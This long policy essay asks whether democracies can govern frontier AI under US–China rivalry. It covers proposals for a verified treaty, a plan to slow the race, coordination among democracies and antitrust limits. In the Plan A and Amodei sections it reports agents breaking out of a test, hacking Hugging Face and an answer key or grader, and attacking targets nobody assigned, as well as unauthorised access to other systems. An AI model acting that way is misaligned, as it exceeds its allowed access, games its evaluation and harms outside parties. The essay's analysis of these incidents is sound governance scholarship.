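# Democratic governance of advanced AI in a divided world: whether it can keep pace, and what can be done without a world government

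## The question, the terms and where AI stands in December 2026

Democratic governance of advanced AI means that the people who make rules for the most capable AI systems have the public's authority, are open to its participation and must answer to it. This is hard to achieve because a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these systems, while people in every country use them or live with their effects. A translator in Lima, for example, has no vote in either of the two states that could regulate those companies. No world body can impose a rule on either state against its will, because each holds a veto in the United Nations Security Council, which can bind member states on matters of security. The general term for this condition is geopolitical fragmentation, in which rival states distrust each other and no authority above them can make or enforce rules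 for all.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but left open whether anyone should use them. The tools would allow pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting development. In the same month, a UN panel concluded that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling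 to keep up*).

### What makes governance democratic

Democratic governance has three components: authorisation, participation and accountability. A rule about AI can easily have one of them and lack the rest.

Authorisation means that the people who make a rule got the power to make it from the public, usually by election or by delegation from someone elected. The European Union's AI Act has it, since the elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the Act in 2024. A safety policy that a company writes for itself lacks this authorisation. Anthropic, for example, has set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. The threshold may be sensible, but voters had no part in setting it, either directly or through their representatives.

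Participation means that, between elections, members of the public help shape a decision. A government might choose a hundred residents by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and ask them whether AI should decide welfare claims. The residents would spend several weekends questioning experts and debating with one another, then report their conclusions. Such a group is called a mini-public. An opinion poll involves people much less, because respondents need not learn about the issue or settle it with anyone who disagrees.

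Accountability means that those who hold power must explain their actions to someone who can check the explanation and act on it. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR openly disagreed with Anthropic in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that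 those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR, an outside organization, gained inside access and publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is a real but limited form of accountability. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, and no public body appointed it.

### A test of keeping pace

The claim that democracy cannot "keep pace" with AI is too vague to test without a definition. A workable one is that a rule keeps pace if it is in force before the capability it addresses is in wide use, and if rule-makers can revise it as fast as that capability changes.

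The Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans use chatbots every day. If the United States introduced its first rule today on how chatbots may talk to people in distress, the rule would come too late to meet the condition on timing, even if it did good afterwards. A rule that arrives early can still fail the condition on revision. If a legislature needs two years to amend a statute, and the capability the statute describes changes beyond recognition in one, the statute will be out of date for the second year of each cycle.

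The test measures only speed, so a foolish rule can pass it. Some capabilities matter most inside the companies that develop them, long before a customer sees them. For these, "wide use" should mean routine use by the developers' own staff.

### Models, compute and self-improvement

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a computer turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Computers set the parameters during training, by running the model over enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the parameters little by little so that the outputs improve. After training, the parameters stay fixed and a computer applies them to each new request, which engineers call inference. Training a large model is expensive and happens rarely, in a few places, while inference happens every time someone types a question.

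Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there today. Many current systems work as agents, which means they carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, without a person directing each step.

Training and running an AI model both take compute, or computing power, which is measured in operations or in chips. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, training GPT-4 in 2023 required about 25,000 graphics processing units, the specialised chips that do most AI work, and by 2030 the number could rise to millions. Governments take an interest in compute because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot do with ideas. They can also set a training-compute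 threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. Such a threshold does not account for the better results developers can get by letting a finished model run for longer on each problem.

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, which agents can now partly do. Agents shorten the time between an idea and a tested result, the results go into a better model, and the better model makes better agents, which shorten that time further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict that automating this work would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Whether that happens depends on whether the gains from each round outpace the rising difficulty of the next improvement,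 and on inputs that software cannot supply, especially chips.

### Who leads, and with what hardware

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models available to the public. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

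The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, runs in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers can draw. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to conclude that the data centre holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

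To compare Chinese and American chips, analysts convert both into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. One 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips alone come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye estimate that the whole site has 81,000, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as many. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

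This comparison covers only two sites, which may not represent their countries, and the interval is wide, but chip production figures support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each and concluded that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030, even though its chips will improve a good deal.

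China is short of compute, yet its models surprisingly trail American ones by months rather than years. People who focus on the chip shortage may conclude that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, while those who focus on the models may conclude the opposite. President Trump has taken the second view and resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. Whether the two governments could strike a bargain is a separate question from who is ahead.

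### How much AI research AI now does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers changed the mix of tasks over those months and may have learned what to delegate, which may explain part of the rise.

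Performance is also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents.

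By Anthropic's measure, its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The 26% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is based on a different measure.

All of these numbers measure activity, which can increase without speeding up progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more useful for judging progress because its researchers looked at the resulting models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of progress at the old rate would take a little over six months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not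 explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Other analyses of the benchmarks put it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to research questions that lack them. Still, OpenAI already uses agents routinely, and their success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. If a first rule on automated AI research took effect now, wide use would already have begun, and policymakers would have to revise the rule within months to keep up with the technology.

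Some of the people running this research want it to go more slowly. In September, when OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its work, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### What Americans think of the pace

Most Americans agree with Pachocki about the speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary from the AP-NORC polling centre, reports that in a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Earlier polls found similar results. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say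 AI is advancing too quickly*), and about six in ten registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too fast (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Confidence in the people who would have to act is low. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly.

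These answers show general concern but not support for any particular rule. "Too fast" is easy to say, and the pollsters did not ask what people would give up for a slower pace. The polls also cover only one of the two countries that matter most.

### Six positions and four questions

Advocates of a verified agreement want the United States and China to accept common limits on frontier AI and to check that each keeps them. Others would begin with the democracies, which could set shared rules and use their control over chips and markets to draw other states in. Supporters of a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies with none in charge of the others, think many partial institutions can do what no single agency would get the authority to do. Proponents of citizen deliberation would give mini-publics a regular part in decisions about AI, because they think ordinary people can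 judge hard questions when they have time and evidence. Others want to spread ownership and control through publicly funded models and models that anyone can download, so that a few companies or governments cannot dominate the technology. Pessimists think partial measures will fail because a single developer outside the rules could cause a disaster. In their view, only limits binding on every state, perhaps even a world government, would be adequate.

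The disagreement among them comes down to four questions:

- Can rival states reach an agreement and check that it is kept?
- Can democratic decisions be made at the speed of AI?
- Can countries without frontier developers influence those that have them?
- Do citizens' recommendations change what AI developers and governments do?

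## The case for a verified agreement between rival states

Advocates of a verified agreement start from a danger that rival states share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system, or give it goals compatible with human interests. Nor can anyone predict confidently from a trained model's parameters what it will do in a new situation. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, whichever country built it, so the winner of the race would gain nothing.

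Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments hold the nuclear industry to a far lower level of risk. Their argument depends heavily on that estimate, which comes from surveys and personal judgement because there are no past cases to count. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will think a halt sacrifices far too much. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt would also reduce other risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and mass unemployment, though less drastic measures might help with some of those.

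A government that accepts the danger of advanced AI still has a reason to keep developing it, because a rival might not stop. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two countries must therefore bind each other first, then bring in or restrain everyone else. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a milder case, arguing that efforts to keep AI under control need time above all,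 and that the United States and China can create that time together.

Supporters say the agreement would not amount to a world government because it would cover one technology, each state would enforce it at home through its own agency, and any state could withdraw. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while keeping separate governments.

Some supporters of talks between the US and China do not want a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the current dialogue as an arms-control negotiation.

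### How the regime would work

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out the main parts of such a regime, most of them taken from the Scher draft. Barnett also helped write that draft, and both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. The later paper therefore develops the earlier one and does not provide independent support for it.

The regime Scher and colleagues propose would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough to stop developers from repeating some of their past training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running their older models but could do only limited further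 training on them.

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into a declared data centre open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could go on using them for permitted work. The threshold is 16 because a single hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for breaking the ban. Running at realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

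Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared data centre. Concentrated production makes this easier. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. States outside the agreement could expect to be refused if they tried to buy these chips.

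The most controversial part is a limit on research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and estimates cited by Barnett range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates and in just over one year at the fastest. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips, but not on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview.

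Finally, the two powers would inspect each other. Each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the agreement's technical body learned. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But every member of the governing council would have to consent, and the council would start with just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, informants and pressure. The draft permits sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

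### Why the limit falls on training

Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors therefore need to watch a limited number of enormous data centres to control training, but they would have to watch small clusters all over the world to control the use of a dangerous model.

A state also could not undo its mistake by deleting the model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even if a government destroyed every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. Barnett concludes that states should stop such models before anyone trains them. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, the regime uses the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger.

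The regime allows people to keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett's definition of that term includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. The assumption looks weaker than it did when Barnett's paper came out in August, given METR's later view that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If models now in use can substantially speed up the building of dangerous ones, a ceiling on training comes too late to be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor use.

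### How governments could lose the option

Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later wanted to, and does not ask them to decide now that it must stop. The paper describes 15 developments, in four groups, that would make restraint harder.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production becomes too dispersed to track | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
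| Weakening of the training threshold | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; its parameters escape or a developer releases them; a model that can copy itself and run without human help gets loose | | |
| Loss of political feasibility | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts, for example through a US–China war | AI companies lobby successfully; states refuse inspection; threats against violators lack credibility |

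The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are open to argument. For example, Barnett rates the spread of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also says that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single rating. A government that refuses foreign inspectors can admit them two years later, but it cannot make a widely known algorithm secret again. Reversible failures can also lead to permanent ones, since a developer could train a dangerous model while inspectors are kept out.

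One of the five nearly irreversible developments, the improvement of algorithms, is happening all the time. For the others, Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is or how to recognise it, and concludes that governments should act early. The weakness of this argument is that it has no measurable trigger, so someone could have made it five years ago and could make it again five years from now. It supports inexpensive preparation much better than it supports an immediate halt.

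Barnett recommends preparing by tracking chips, developing monitoring devices, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. Some of these steps have political drawbacks. For example, Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to count but leave more of them with a few giant companies.

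### Plan A: a slower race in place of a halt

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a different bargain. The non-profit is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The new scenario, subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

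The scenario's foundations are much the same as those of the Scher draft. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and put them in data centres that each side could audit, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text.

Both countries would, however, raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together until the mid-2030s, when AI would match the best human experts. They would then pause and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements decay over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lasted barely 15 years. A cheater with the missing 1.5% of chips might build something decisive after a decade or more. Ordinary progress would also eventually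 let people train dangerous models on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want a halt that could last for decades.

The plans also differ on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict it, while Plan A would publish nearly everything that happens in the data centres where companies train models, keeping only customers' use private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that openness would improve safety research and expose any values that a company had secretly built into its models. But publishing a more efficient training method would also make it available to people outside the monitored data centres.

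The main disagreement is about whether people can contain AI that equals the best human experts. Such models would count as catastrophically dangerous under Barnett's definition, so Plan A would deliberately build the systems that the other regime is meant to prevent. It would keep them in heavily guarded data centres, with AIs from rival companies watching for sabotage. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on early AIs to solve alignment. A recent incident described by Kokotajlo lends some support to their caution. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure than that test environment, but they would also have to contain far more capable AIs.

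Plan A includes a way to undo progress if the deal collapses. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's homeland. Scher and colleagues mention similar measures but leave them out of their draft. Plan A estimates only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

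In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious regulation at home. A few weeks later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that it may be better to start with American rules, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down too. Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now agrees. This argument weakens but does not refute the claim that no state can risk slowing down alone. If Chinese companies mainly follow, they could close the gap during an American pause and then find it harder to move ahead. A treaty might therefore be unnecessary for a short pause but would still be needed for a long one.

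### Two governments deciding for everyone

The Scher draft puts power in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body and approve inspections, and each member would have a veto. The two countries could also amend the agreement by themselves. Other parties could suggest amendments, which the Council would have to consider but need not adopt. They could also attend a review conference every three years.

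This arrangement is poor democracy. American voters elect one of the two governments, but Chinese citizens have no comparable say over the other, and the translator in Lima would have no say over either. If Peru joined, its larger chip clusters would be inspected. If it stayed out, it would lose access to AI chips, and members with credible evidence that someone there was building superintelligence could bomb the data centre. This weakens the claim that an agreement between two states is not a world government. On this one subject, the two states would write a rule and claim the right to enforce it on a country that had never accepted it, though they would not otherwise rule Peru.

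Plan A would also give other countries little voting power. Alexander expects them to become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls including them "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Under the Scher draft, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it learned. Its director could share detailed information with the public only if he or she judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. A state that used force would at least have to publish its reasons and targets.

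Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly. In an emergency the director could change the compute thresholds immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the Council approved it for longer. Because the arrangement leaves almost everyone out of its decisions, it could act faster than most legislatures and would easily meet the condition that rule-makers revise a rule as fast as the technology changes.

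Legislatures could repair part of this. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law binding American companies, as it did after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. American representatives would then vote on the limits before they took effect. Ratification in China would add much less, because voters there do not choose the national legislature in competitive elections. On the American side, the Council could later rewrite the agreement without returning to Congress. Negotiators could close this loophole by requiring ratification for major amendments and leaving only technical details to the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction.

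Public reporting would help with accountability, and it is compatible with confidential inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly publishes detailed reports while protecting industrial secrets. Plan A's open research would reveal far more. But people also need a way to act on what they learn, and a published training record would not give someone in Lima the power to remove a member of the Council.

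Another reply is that more states could join later. The Scher draft allows the Council to expand, and Plan A would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Under Plan A, the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, would join long before a country like Peru. Expanding this way would be an improvement because it would spread power among more of the states that already have some leverage, but it would still leave out most of the people affected.

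Scher and colleagues also reply to critics that, without an agreement, a private company would likely build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If they are right about how close superintelligence is, control by two governments would be better than control by a few executives. But the agreement would also create dangers, because it would give states new powers to question AI researchers and monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards, but these would be much harder to secure in China than in the United States.

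Barnett's concern with keeping options open suggests a better democratic defence. A public can later lift limits on AI, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. This defence works only if voters can in fact lift the limits. Under the Scher draft, Beijing could veto any relaxation, even one that Americans had elected a government to bring about. The United States could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The draft deliberately makes leaving difficult because one departure could restart the race. A vote in each legislature every few years on whether to renew the agreement would give the public more control, but the agreement could collapse at any of those votes.

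## The case for democracies coordinating first

The United States can set rules for its own AI companies without China's agreement, and friendly democracies make most of the chips and chip-making machines those companies depend on. Some people who share the fear of a race therefore want democratic states to first agree on safety rules among themselves, keep their lead in AI, and deal with authoritarian rivals from that position.

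One argument for democracies coordinating first is that allies who already cooperate can strike a deal sooner than rivals can. Another is about who should hold power. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. If an authoritarian government writes those rules, the people living under it cannot vote it out. Anthropic had already called for democracies to keep the lead after the Paris AI summit in 2025. The company benefits when Chinese competitors lack chips, so its argument needs support from people with less at stake.

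### From a request for tools to a call to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and political, for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later grew to 1,171. Their worry is informative because they work close to the technology, but the letter cannot show how many of their colleagues disagree. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

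On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

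He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate broadly supports him.

Amodei was also alarmed by the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars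 in damage.

The incident is good evidence that current agents can behave this way, but much weaker evidence of what agents will be able to do in a year. That part of the forecast is Amodei's own judgement. He has stronger evidence for treating the problem as one for the whole industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

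### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes a plan with three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including the way it trains them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
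3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. The steps need not happen strictly in order. Amodei expects some to be much harder than others, so talks with China could take place while the democracies are still organising themselves.

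Evaluators come first on the list because companies need to know that their rivals are keeping any promise to slow down. An evaluator with an employee's access might be able to tell whether a company is secretly training a stronger model, or how much it uses its best model for research, which cannot be learned by testing a finished model. The proposed treaty between states has the same verification problem, but the problem is easier to solve between companies under one legal system.

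Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. METR has no such backing and depends on Anthropic for access.

The White House took up part of the idea on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so a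 company that broke it would face no penalty under it. This is the weakness Karpf identified.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law limits coordination among companies by forbidding competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider a justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A joint promise to slow the development of better models resembles an agreement to cut output, while a shared testing standard is easier to defend.

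Safety may not be a sufficient defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem most sharply. The analysis quotes a leading developer, which expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several companies could each be willing to stop on those terms but fear a lawsuit if they told one another and agreed on a date.

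Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least make them possible. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they cite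 the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals, not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They would have to prove that such an agreement exists, and public support for a competitor's essay is weak evidence of one. Their worry is still reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also use the discussion to protect profits or shut out newcomers.

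Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for companies this powerful, Huamani reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Another Lawfare article suggests a more modest remedy, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help researchers share test results, but it would do less for companies that wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI.

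A statute would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that separately obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require its companies to pace frontier development with essentially no further preparation, though preparing would make the rules more effective and less costly.

Amodei has moved in this direction. In September, his plan was for the companies to coordinate with government support. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together. It also outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

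Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too.

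### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing America's lead. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for an extra year or two, because Chinese models are perhaps nine months behind at most. If American companies made no progress for a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would be gone within the year. He asks only for slower progress, which would use up the lead more gradually, but the plan still works best if China slows too or the democracies can widen the gap.

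China might also slow down, even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that its companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

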